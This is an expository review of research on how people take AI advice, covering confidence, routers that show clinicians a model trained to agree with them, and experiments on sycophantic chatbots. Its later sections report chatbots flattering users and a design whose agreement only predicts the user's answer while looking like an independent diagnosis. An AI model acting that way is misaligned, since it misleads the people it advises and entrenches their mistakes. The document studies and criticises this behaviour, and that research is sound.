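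Warning people that the AI is probably wrong may not be enough. In the weaker group of reviews, the AI was right only one time in five, so a participant who always chose the opposite answer would have been right four times in five. Yet the descriptions didn't improve accuracy on those reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. But with two similar woodpeckers, the AI alone made people less accurate, and the descriptions prevented this. People could see the difference between the birds once they had a reason to look for it.

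### Two adjustable guarantees

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, let the user set limits on two kinds of AI mistake. In a harm error, the AI leaves out the right answer although the person already has it. In a missed recovery, the person lacks the right answer and the AI fails to supply it. (Their own terms are "counterfactual harm" and "complementarity" errors.)

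The person and the AI exchange messages over several rounds. In each round the person proposes a set of possible answers, and the AI replies with its own set. The AI has a probability p for each answer, and two thresholds determine which answers it lists:

- An answer the person has just proposed goes in if 1 − p ≤ τ.
- Any other answer goes in if 1 − p ≤ λ.

For example, suppose τ is 0.9 and λ is 0.6. The AI keeps any of the clinician's diagnoses to which it assigns a probability of at least 10%, and adds any others to which it assigns at least 40%. Suppose she proposes a mole or a dermatofibroma (a harmless skin growth), and the AI assigns 55% to melanoma, 30% to mole and 5% to dermatofibroma. Its reply keeps mole, drops dermatofibroma and adds melanoma.

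Users can define the mistakes differently. They might want the AI to protect a right answer only if the person has proposed it two rounds in a row, or to protect it if the person has ever proposed it. In the experiments, harm errors counted in every round, but missed recoveries counted only in the last.

Once the true answer is known, the method adjusts both thresholds. For harm errors the rule is

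new τ = max{0, τ + η(E − ε)}

where E is 1 if the AI made a harm error on that case and 0 if it didn't, ε is the user's target rate, and η is the size of the steps. The rule for λ is the same, with missed recoveries and their own target δ. If ε is 5% and η is 0.1, a harm error raises τ by 0.095 and a case without one lowers it by 0.005. One error therefore cancels 19 cases without an error, so τ stays level only if about one case in 20 has an error.

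If both thresholds start at zero, then after T cases the share with a harm error is at most

ε + (1 + η) / (ηT)

When τ reaches 1, the AI keeps everything the person proposes and can't make a harm error, so τ never rises above 1 + η. Each error raises τ, so this limit on τ also limits the number of errors. With η at 0.1, the extra term is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases. The same argument works for missed recoveries. The guarantee holds whatever the person does, even if their behaviour changes over time, which is true of few results in this field.

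The limit on harm errors, in which the AI leaves out a right answer the person had, is weaker than it first appears because it applies to the share of all cases. If the person has the right answer in only a fifth of cases, a 5% target lets the AI leave it out in a quarter of them. An AI that listed every possible answer would also meet both targets while being useless. And because the AI can't tell which of the person's answers are right, a stricter limit makes it keep more of the wrong ones too, so the user has to choose how many wrong answers to accept in exchange for fewer harm errors.

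Noorani and colleagues tested the method with 50 people, who completed 20 trials each. Participants saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many triangles, for example, it contained, giving a range of three whole numbers. An AI based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash looked at a noisy copy of the picture and replied with a set of numbers. Participants saw the picture again for half a second and revised their range, the AI replied again, and they gave a final range. Each person used one of three versions of the AI.

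| Version | Target for harm errors | Target for missed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

People gave up right answers more often with version B than with A, and recovered from wrong ones more often with A than with C. The method predicts the direction of both differences. With version A, people who started with the right number gave it up in 5.1% of trials without a harm error and in 35.3% of trials with one. With version B, people who didn't start with the right number reached it in 35.8% of trials where the AI supplied it and in 6.4% of trials where the AI didn't.

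The comparisons within a version are less convincing than those between versions, because the AI probably left out the right number more often on hard pictures, where people would have wavered anyway. The researchers saw the same pattern in simulated medical consultations, where one language model played the person and another played the adviser. But everyone in the human experiment had some version of the method, so the experiment can't show whether the method beats ordinary advice.

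### Different help for different tasks

Cohen and colleagues' other results suggest that no one kind of help works best everywhere, which would make all these methods harder to apply. In the visual puzzles, people were right 24.6% of the time without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap of the important parts of the image, or the AI's probabilities to its answer made no significant difference.

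The researchers then gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that was again right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Kept or adopted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
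| AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group with the AI's own explanations beat the AI. These explanations made people more willing to accept right answers and better at catching wrong ones, and raising reliance alone can't do both. This may be because a written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a picture. But the two experiments also used different models and explanations, and the AI's probabilities on the logic questions were often very high even when it was wrong, so the results can't show which difference mattered. They do suggest that a developer should test the display on the actual task before building a second model.

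### How these methods compare with a router

The methods differ from Amin and colleagues' specialist router in the information they need and in what the person sees.

| Method | What it needs to know about the person | Who makes the final decision | Is the advice the system's best estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to defer | How often people are right on each kind of case | The person or the AI | The AI's answer is final on its own cases |
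| Selective advice (Noti and Chen) | Their first answer to each case, and earlier people's answers | The person | Yes, when shown |
| Personalised help | Results with each kind of help | The person | Yes, when shown |
| Descriptions of failures | Nothing | The person | Yes, with a warning where it is weak |
| Two guarantees | Their proposed answers in each round | The person | Partly, since it favours or disfavours answers they proposed |
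| Specialist router with the shortcut | Past answers and self-confidence, for training only | The person | Not when the aligned specialist's answer appears |

Commercial routers, like the cascades described earlier, usually choose between language models by cost and query difficulty, without including a model meant to agree with the user.

Noti and Chen kept their risk algorithm separate from the advising policy partly to keep the advice honest. If developers trained the two as one system, it might learn to give biased estimates that push people towards better decisions. Amin and colleagues' aligned specialist is open to a similar objection. When the specialist answers "mole", the clinician may reasonably take that as evidence about the spot, although the specialist has only predicted what she would say.

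The drawback of showing her the best estimate may also be smaller than the theory of routing assumes. In the worked example, a specialist that was always right did as well as one that agreed with her once she accepted 15% of its corrections. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students answered visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, they adopted it 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own answer and 36% when they were most confident. On their own, they got only 37% of the puzzles right, and they had read that the AI was about 76% accurate, so an experienced clinician might be harder to persuade.

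The router's main practical advantage is that it needs no input from the person while they work. Noti and Chen's policy needs a first answer to every case, and Noorani and colleagues' method needs a new set of answers in every round. A busy clinician may not want to provide either, but without them the system has to guess which cases she is sure about.

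## Whether contradicting confident people costs the AI its influence

The case for showing a clinician a model that agrees with her assumes that she takes less advice when she is sure of her own answer, and that an AI that contradicts her on those cases loses influence over her on the cases where she is unsure. Amin and colleagues assume strict versions of both claims, in which she ignores all advice once her confidence passes a threshold, and each percentage point of disagreement above that threshold lowers her reliance below it by a full point. Experiments support the direction of both claims, but the effects look more gradual than Amin and colleagues assume, and the second can disappear or even reverse when people learn how accurate the adviser is.

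### How self-confidence changes what people do with advice

In a study by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students solved visual puzzles with advice from an AI. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer less often as their confidence rose, with the rate falling from 81.8% to 35.9%. Across 206 disagreements, each one-point rise on the five-point confidence scale was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. The advice came from a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in one block of puzzles and from a smaller network trained on such puzzles in the other. The researchers found no sign that the link between confidence and adoption differed between the two.

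If everyone stopped listening at the same level of confidence, the adoption rate would drop from 100% to zero at that level. Among the students, it seems to have fallen more gradually. The least confident kept their own answer nearly one time in five, and the most confident still switched more than a third of the time. Each student could still have a sharp threshold, because the group's average would fall gradually if those thresholds differed. But to fit these data, the threshold rule would also need some people who keep listening however sure they are.

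The evidence is weak because the researchers ran this analysis after the fact and observed the students' confidence without varying it. A student who is sure of most answers may also be stubborn in general, in which case part of the slope reflects differences between students.

If the slope is real, it is a problem for a complementary AI, whose errors on easy cases are harmless only if people ignore them. In the worked example for routing, the complementary AI contradicts the clinician on 40 of every 100 cases where she is confident. If her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, the AI is wrong in about 34 of those disagreements and right in about 6. If she switched to the AI's answer as often as the most confident students did, the team's accuracy would fall from 81.5% to about 76.6%. A clinician who is right nine times in ten should be harder to persuade than students who solved 37% of the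 puzzles alone, but switching in even one in ten of these disagreements would lower the team's accuracy by 1.4 points. People classifying everyday objects in the WoofNette experiment showed no such loss, so it may not arise when the right answer is obvious. Where it does arise, it is a reason to give good advice on easy cases, which an accurate model can do as well as an agreeing one.

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, split advice-taking into two stages. A person first heeds or ignores the advice and, if they heed it, then combines it with their own view. In their experiments, participants' beliefs about how well people and AIs perform a task affected whether they heeded the advice. Once they did, they used advice from people and from AI in similar ways. On this account, contradicting a confident clinician would reduce the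 AI's influence at the first stage, by lowering her opinion of its ability.

### When agreement is evidence of skill

A clinician who rarely learns the true diagnosis can still compare the AI's answers with her own. How much she learns from this depends on how good she is. For yes-or-no questions, and assuming again that her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, the disagreement formula from the theory of routing gives these rates:

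| Clinician's accuracy | Disagreement with an AI that errs on 5% of cases | Disagreement with an AI that errs on 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 34% |
| 70% | 32% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

At 90% accuracy, she can tell the two AIs apart fairly quickly. If she starts out thinking an AI is equally likely to be the better or the worse one, three disagreements in 20 cases make the odds about 6 to 1 that it is the better one, and seven make them about 16 to 1 that it is the worse one. If she is only guessing, she disagrees with each AI half the time, and more cases won't help her tell them apart. So it makes sense for her to judge an AI mainly on the cases where she is confident, if she is also more accurate on those cases.

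*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) proposes that people judge an adviser roughly by how confident they are in their own answers when the adviser agrees or disagrees. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer and hears an adviser disagree should give the adviser a 20% chance of being right. Someone who ignores their own confidence and counts every disagreement as the adviser's mistake will underrate good advisers. If a clinician who is right in 90% of cases did this, an AI that is always right would seem no better than she is, because it would agree with her in only 90% of cases. By giving more weight to the answers she is surest of, she can discover that an adviser is better than she is.

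Amin and colleagues' reliance rule corresponds to the cruder method, since it sets reliance equal to the raw rate of agreement. A clinician who knew she was 90% accurate could infer from 14% disagreement that the AI's error rate was 5%, and would have good reason to follow the AI more than 86% of the time.

Either method fails when the adviser and the person share mistakes. In one experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung included an adviser designed to agree with participants on about 79% of their right answers and 83% of their wrong ones, so an ideal reasoner would have become slightly less sure of an answer when this adviser agreed. A specialist model trained on a clinician's answers creates a similar problem, because its agreement shows how well it predicts her and may be weak evidence of its skill at diagnosis.

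### When people have only agreement to go on

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people judge a model this way. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. In the first experiment, 301 participants each made 30 predictions, first alone and then again after seeing a model's answer. Nobody told them whether they or the model had been right.

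People in a pilot had felt confident about the first 20 cases and had mostly answered them the same way. Each of three groups saw a different model, which gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. All three models were right on 70% of them. People in the pilot had felt unsure about the last ten cases, and the models gave identical answers to these. Any difference in how much the groups relied on the models in those ten cases therefore came from what they had seen earlier.

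The two extreme models closely resemble the two kinds of adviser, one that agrees with people and one that complements them. The model with full agreement matched the majority on every confident case, including the six where the majority was wrong. The model with the least agreement corrected all six mistakes but made six others on cases the majority got right.

On the unsure cases, participants who had seen the copying model switched to the model's answer more often than those who had seen the correcting one, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49). Their final answers also matched the model's more often (d = 0.34). They rated the copying model as more accurate, reliable and competent, although it was no more accurate, and they followed it more whether it was right or wrong. This is good evidence for the second claim in the situation Amin and colleagues have in mind, where the person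 has no other way to judge the AI.

The size of the effect fits their formula less well. Participants' first answers matched the least agreeing model on 45% of the confident cases and the most agreeing one on 90%, a gap of 46 points before rounding. According to the formula, reliance should have risen by the same amount. But a switching rate lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.5, and the measured difference in reliance, 0.49 standard deviations, is at most about 25 points. Each point of disagreement therefore lowered reliance by at most slightly more than half a point. In the worked example, an effect of half a point per point of disagreement would halve the routed pair's advantage over the complementary AI.

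In their third experiment, again without feedback, Lu and Yin varied whether the models' agreements and disagreements fell on cases people were confident about or unsure about. In every group, the models agreed with the majority on eight of the first 12 cases. When most of the agreements were on confident cases, moving the disagreements to confident cases too lowered later reliance by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. When most of the agreements were on unsure cases, moving the disagreements made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin suspect that people treat a disagreement as an obvious mistake when they are confident, but also take agreement on hard cases as a sign that the model thinks as they do. Amin and colleagues' formula counts only the disagreements on confident cases, so it can't produce this pattern.

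This result is weaker than the one from the first experiment. The groups ended up with different amounts of agreement, so the researchers analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who agreed with the model on at most eight cases. Selecting people by what happened after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways.

### More willing to switch, but less often asked to

An AI that agrees more often has fewer chances to change anyone's mind. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) found in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* that people saw decision aids as more accurate, useful and predictable when the aids were more similar to them. People were also more likely to take a similar aid's advice when it contradicted their own view. But dissimilar aids disagreed with them more often and so had more influence on their decisions overall.

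Suppose an AI similar to a clinician objects in 10 of every 100 cases, and she accepts half of its objections. It changes five of her decisions. A dissimilar AI that objects in 40 cases and persuades her in 30% of them changes 12. Some of those 12 changes will be for the worse, so more influence doesn't always mean more benefit. But the finding still shows why trust alone is a poor goal for a developer. In the terms used for routing, the benefit depends on the clinician's reliance on the AI multiplied by how much better its answer is than hers. Similarity tends to increase her reliance but reduce the improvement the AI can offer.

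### What people do once they learn how accurate the AI is

In Lu and Yin's second experiment, the cases were the same, but after the first 20 predictions the 466 participants learned how accurate the model had been on them, which was either 50% or 80%. The model had agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the cases. Participants relied more on the model with the higher accuracy, by 0.32 to 0.39 standard deviations, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect of its own. Among participants who saw the more accurate model, reliance was slightly higher for those it had contradicted more often, but this difference could be due to chance.

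In Lu and Yin's explanation, people begin to doubt themselves when they learn that an adviser that often disagreed with them was mostly right. The disagreement formula supports this reasoning. If a model is right on 80% of cases and its errors are unrelated to a person's, agreeing on half the cases means the person was right half the time, and agreeing on 80% means the person was always right. People who know the model's accuracy can therefore learn something about their own skill from its disagreements with them.

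Telling people how accurate the AI is would be much cheaper than building a second model to earn their trust. But this might not suit a complementary AI, whose overall accuracy can be unimpressive because it makes more errors on easy cases. A developer could instead report accuracy on the cases people find hard, but Lu and Yin didn't test this.

Pescetelli and Yeung compared people who got feedback after every case with people who got none. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which held more, and rated their confidence. They then heard an adviser, presented as a recorded voice with a photograph of a woman's face, give an opinion. The half who got feedback heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The advisers were virtual humans, so the results apply to AI only indirectly.

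In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers' errors were unrelated to the participants' own. Accurate advisers influenced participants more than inaccurate ones did, even without feedback. This supports the idea that agreement can substitute for feedback under these conditions.

The second experiment, also with 46 people, varied the advisers' accuracy and agreement independently. Each adviser was right about 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant about 80% or 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect, but people still gave somewhat higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often.

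For the third experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung designed three advisers with the same overall accuracy (70%) and the same overall rate of agreement (58%). They differed only on cases that the participant had got right:

| Adviser | Agreement when the participant was right and unsure | Agreement when the participant was right and sure |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-sharing | 60% | 80% |
| Unbiased | 70% | 70% |
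| Anti-bias | 80% | 60% |

When the participant was wrong, all three agreed 30% of the time. Each case had only two possible answers, so the anti-bias adviser, like a complementary AI, was more accurate where people were unsure and less accurate where they were confident. The opposite was true of the bias-sharing adviser.

Among the 23 participants without feedback, the bias-sharing adviser earned the most trust and had the most influence. Its lead was statistically significant only over the unbiased adviser, at about one standard deviation in trust and half a standard deviation in influence. Its lead over the anti-bias adviser, the comparison that matters most for routing, could be due to chance. The hypothesis also predicted that people would trust the anti-bias adviser least, but they trusted the unbiased adviser least.

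The 25 participants with feedback instead trusted the anti-bias adviser more than the bias-sharing one, by about one standard deviation. Its advice also moved them more, although the evidence for this second difference was borderline. Pescetelli and Yeung conclude that people with feedback valued an adviser for telling them something they didn't already know. A complementary adviser can therefore earn people's trust while contradicting them when they are sure, if they find out often enough who was right. A clinician who gets biopsy results for only some of her patients is somewhere between the participants with feedback and those without.

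### Agreement on cases where people are unsure

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found that whether a model's advice agreed with people's own answers at first had little effect on how much they relied on it later. They asked people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. In the first 15 cases, the researchers chose between two models' predictions so that the advice matched the participant's answer on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. They then measured how much participants relied on the advice in 15 more cases. Of the 862 people they recruited, 493 passed the attention checks.

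More agreement didn't steadily increase reliance on the model. Without feedback, participants in the middle-agreement group switched to the model's answer about nine percentage points more often than those in the low-agreement group, but the evidence for this difference was weak. The high-agreement group showed no further rise. The researchers therefore caution against assuming that people treat algorithms as they treat other people.

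The result is less of a problem for Amin and colleagues than it first appears, because the experiment varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, and the reliance formula leaves those cases out. The formula therefore predicts no effect from varying agreement on them, which is close to what happened. Participants had also read that the predictions came from a well-calibrated model, and they saw its probabilities. As in Lu and Yin's second experiment, they could judge the model by something other than how often it agreed with them.

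Another finding fits the theory less well. Participants who learned the outcome after each of the first 15 cases relied on the model less afterwards. In the low-agreement group, for example, their final answers matched the model's on 66% of cases, compared with 76% without feedback. The models were right only about two thirds of the time, so feedback showed people many errors. Feedback can therefore make people better at choosing between advisers and also less willing to follow any of them.

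When people got no feedback, agreement also raised their confidence in their own predictive ability, which was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale in the middle group than in the low group. Amin and colleagues treat self-confidence as fixed. If agreement raises it, some cases will move from the unsure region to the confident one, where people take less advice. An agreeing specialist could then increase reliance on advice in unsure cases while making those cases fewer.

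### Being considerate without agreeing

People may also resent an AI for reasons unrelated to its answers. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied 287 people who played a computer game alongside AI agents. Player and agent each steered a square to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points, and their scores counted towards a team total. Unlike an adviser, the agent acted for itself, and the person couldn't overrule it.

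One agent ignored what the human was doing and chased the best targets. Another, called Omit, used the same planning method but left alone any target the human was already pursuing. Each person played with two of five agents and then chose the one they preferred. People chose the agent that ignored them in only 20% of its pairings when targets were scarce and 23% when they were plentiful, compared with 65% and 62% for Omit. Yet Omit's teams scored only about as well as those of the agent that ignored people.

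Neither the human's score nor the agent's strongly predicted which agent people preferred. People favoured agents whose scores were closer to their own, and when targets were scarce, they disliked agents that took targets they were already chasing. The most popular agent under scarcity went for the low-value targets that people were least likely to want. It became popular by dividing the work with people rather than imitating their choices. The nearest equivalent in advice may be an AI that stays silent when the clinician is sure, but choosing a favourite teammate in a game is weak evidence about whose diagnosis a doctor would follow.

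## Whether agreeing with people entrenches their mistakes

An AI that agrees with a clinician's mistake can do harm in three ways. It can leave the mistake uncorrected, which is why no adviser in the worked example for routing could take the team above 95%. It can also make her more confident in the wrong answer, so that she stops looking for other answers. And if the AI agrees with her whether or not she is right, its agreement can't help her tell right answers from wrong ones, although she may still treat it as a second opinion.

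Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an aligned AI risks reinforcing poor decisions. But their theory treats the person's confidence as fixed and counts only whether the final answer is right, so it covers only whether the AI fails to correct a mistake, not whether it reinforces one.

### How an AI's confidence changes a person's own

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's self-confidence moves towards an AI's. Their 270 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. Each made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI, and 40 alone again, and gave their confidence in every answer. In the middle stage, they saw the AI's answer and confidence after giving their own. The AI was right on 80% of those cases, and its average confidence was also 80%. Participants' own answers were right 64%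 of the time.

The researchers measured the gap between each person's average self-confidence and the AI's average confidence. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations smaller in the stage with the AI than in the stage before it, and still 0.30 smaller when participants later worked without the AI. Participants rated their own answers before they saw the AI's, so any influence must have carried over from earlier cases.

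A third of the participants made the final decision themselves after seeing the AI's answer, as a clinician would. The gap between their average confidence and the AI's narrowed from 7.9 percentage points in their first answers to 3.0 in their final ones. It was smallest when the final answer agreed with the AI's.

Participants became no more accurate during the experiment, so for many of them the shift in confidence was unjustified. In the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence would make them more overconfident. At the start, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link was no longer detectable during the stage with the AI or afterwards.

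Half of the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Their confidence moved 0.32 standard deviations towards the AI's, compared with 0.53 for the others, and the researchers couldn't detect a lasting shift. Clinicians who rarely learn the true diagnosis don't have this protection.

The main weakness of the experiment is that everyone used the AI. Most participants began less confident than the AI, so practice alone could have raised their confidence and narrowed the gap. The AI also gave its own estimates and wasn't trained to agree with anyone. An aligned specialist could have a worse effect, because a clinician who sees "mole, 95%" may read a prediction of her own answer as the probability that the spot is a mole.

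### Chatbots that take the user's side

Most of the experiments on AI that agrees with people concern sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with, flatter or validate their users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, all about personal conflicts. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from an online forum, whose members had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

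| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives details of the first and third experiments. After the live chat, people rated the sycophantic version 8% higher on capability and reliability, and 9% higher on integrity. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

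These are large effects on conviction, but they don't show how far agreement alone raises it. In the live study, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism lowering people's conviction, and the study had no group without AI that could separate the two effects. The experiments also measured attitudes and intentions, not the accuracy of decisions. The forum's verdict is the nearest thing to a correct answer in the imagined disputes, and the real disputes had no equivalent.

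Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include decisions made without AI, and they measured people's actual choices. Each of their 1,510 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger, or how much tax someone owes. Seven of the 30 had correct answers. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. One chatbot behaved like an ordinary consumer product, and the researchers told the other to help people feel confident in their initial leaning.

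On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments and 77% of the more sycophantic one's supported the participant's first leaning. Yet the ordinary chatbot moved people away from that leaning, bringing the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. On the tasks with correct answers, it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

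The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on how far apart people's choices were. It reduced errors less than the ordinary chatbot did, although this difference was not always statistically significant, and it made people more certain of their answers. Neither chatbot made people's decisions worse than they were without AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot helped because it gave users information as well as support. More than a third of its arguments went against the user's leaning, and those may have been the ones people had overlooked. An aligned specialist that shows only the word "mole" gives no arguments, so the ordinary chatbot's good results are little reason to expect good results from the specialist.

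The experiments also suggest that an AI that is already fairly agreeable may gain little goodwill by agreeing more. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a critical one, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although the evidence for this difference was weak.

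### When agreement carries no information

Suppose the clinician is 70% sure that a spot is a mole and the only alternative is melanoma. An adviser who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers, also says "mole". Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

new odds = old odds × (how often the adviser agrees when she is right / how often it agrees when she is wrong)

Her old odds of being right are 7 to 3. The adviser agrees with her in 80% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong, so its agreement multiplies the odds by four. They become 28 to 3, a probability of about 90%.

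An adviser that always copies her opinion agrees whether she is right or wrong, so its agreement multiplies her odds by one and her belief should stay at 70%. The table also includes an adviser that copies her half the time and otherwise gives an independent opinion, and one that always objects.

| Adviser | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Her belief after agreement | Her belief after disagreement |
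|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 80% accurate | 80% | 20% | 90% | 37% |
| Copies her half the time | 90% | 60% | 78% | 37% |
| Perfect copy | 100% | 100% | 70% | never disagrees |
| Always objects | 0% | 0% | never agrees | 70% |

If she mistakes the copy for an independent adviser, she will be 90% sure of answers that are right only 70% of the time. That extra confidence can change what she does even though her diagnosis stays the same. Suppose she orders a biopsy unless she is at least 85% sure that the spot is a mole. In 100 patients like this one, she would order 100 biopsies on her own judgement and find 30 melanomas, but she would order none after the copy agreed with her.

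The specialist in a router can sometimes disagree with the person it is aligned to. In the worked example, the clinician is right on 90 of every 100 cases where she is confident, and the aligned specialist agrees with her on 95. If all five disagreements are on cases she got wrong, she is right in 90 of the 95 cases where they agree, or 94.7%. If all five are on cases she got right, she is right in 85 of the 95, or 89.5%. The specialist's agreement can therefore raise her chance of being right by at most 4.7 percentage points. Agreement from an independent adviser with 95% accuracy would raise it from 90% to 99.4%.

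As the theory of routing showed, an AI that agrees with her this often must share some of her mistakes. She could work this out only if she knew her own accuracy, which she can't easily learn without feedback.

The specialist's rare disagreements may be more useful than its agreement. A model trained on her past answers has learned what she usually says about spots like this one, so it may disagree when she makes a mistake because she is rushed or tired. It can't catch a mistake she makes habitually, because it has learned to make the same one.

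### Whether the trust is fairly earned

One objection to using a specialist model that agrees with the clinician when she is sure is that the system gains her trust with advice that isn't its best estimate of the diagnosis. If the hospital later reviews a missed melanoma, its records will list "mole" as both the clinician's diagnosis and the AI's, as if the two diagnoses were independent.

A defender of routing can reply that people are usually right when they are confident, so the specialist's answers are usually right too. How often people are right depends on the task, and in the pilot for the WoofNette experiment they were right on only 72% of the images that the researchers expected them to be surer about. The more often confident people are right, the less reason there is to train a model to agree with them, because an honest adviser would contradict them less often. Under Amin and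 colleagues' reliance rule, if a clinician is right 90% of the time when confident, a model that copies her perfectly gains at most ten points of reliance over an always-accurate model. If she is right 99% of the time, it gains at most one point.

Another reply is that an honest "melanoma" would have changed nothing, because she would have followed her own view anyway. This is true by definition under the threshold rule, but in the earlier experiment with visual puzzles, even the most confident students adopted the AI's answer in about a third of disagreements. The decision also involves more than the diagnosis. A clinician who rejects the AI's "melanoma" might still order a biopsy, ask a colleague or see the patient again in a month, and the specialist's "mole" makes each of these less likely.

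The most important reply is that the system uses the trust where its advice helps. In the worked example, the complementary specialist makes a third as many mistakes as she does on the cases where she is unsure. Someone who cares only about patients' outcomes might accept some misleading agreement in return for better decisions on those cases. But they would also have to count any harm from false reassurance, which Amin and colleagues' formula for team accuracy leaves out. The reply also fails if the specialist isn't accurate enough to deserve the trust.

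### What disclosure would change

A developer could answer part of the objection by telling the clinician that the router shows her a prediction of her own answer when she seems sure, and the system's best estimate of the diagnosis when she seems unsure.

Disclosure wouldn't change how often she is right when confident. If she understood the disclosure, she would know to leave her belief at about 70% when a copy agrees with her, so the agreement wouldn't falsely reassure her. But she would then have little reason to read the specialist's answer.

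The reply that she would follow her own view anyway would become stronger, because she would have good reason to ignore a prediction of her own answer. She would also lose any chance of an honest correction, but she would know this and could seek a second opinion.

The disclosure would weaken the argument about using trust where it helps the most. If she trusts the adviser because its agreement looks like evidence of skill, the disclosure removes that evidence. She might then rely on the complementary specialist no more than she would if it were her only adviser, and routing would have no advantage over showing her that specialist every time.

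People may not react so logically. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. The label did not significantly change how much sycophancy affected their judgement. This is weak evidence about routers, though, because knowing that an AI wrote a reply is different from knowing that its developer designed it to agree. Participants in the live chat called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants described the critical one that way. In the experiment with labelled replies, sycophancy had stronger effects among people who saw the adviser as more objective.

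Knowing about the problem in general doesn't seem to change much either. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot had a similar effect on people who named sycophancy or flattery as a major concern about AI and on everyone else. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see that a model is being sycophantic, much as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere, but they leave testing disclaimers to future work.

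If disclosure has no effect on behaviour, the clinician will keep trusting the AI, but she will also keep believing, mistakenly, that it has confirmed her diagnosis. A developer therefore can't assume that a notice on the screen makes the arrangement honest in practice. Telling her instead how accurate the complementary specialist is on cases where people are unsure, as suggested earlier, would at least give her a sound reason to follow its advice.

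### Advisers designed to dissent

If agreement can entrench a clinician's mistakes, building an AI that always argues against her is not a simple way to avoid this. As the table of advisers shows, an adviser that objects to everything is as uninformative as one that agrees with everything, so its objections should leave her belief at 70%. It can help only if its reasons make her consider evidence she had missed.

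The critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live study comes close to such an adviser, since it had instructions to find fault with whatever the user had done. People who talked to it were less convinced they were in the right and more willing to make amends than people who talked to the sycophantic version, but they also trusted it less. It is unclear whether their judgement improved, because the chatbot would also criticise people who had done nothing wrong.

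Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a more reasonable kind of dissent. They compared four versions of one language model. The "objective" version was instructed to assess claims on their merits and disagree respectfully where it saw a problem. Two others were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the last had no special instructions. All four first took a factual test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

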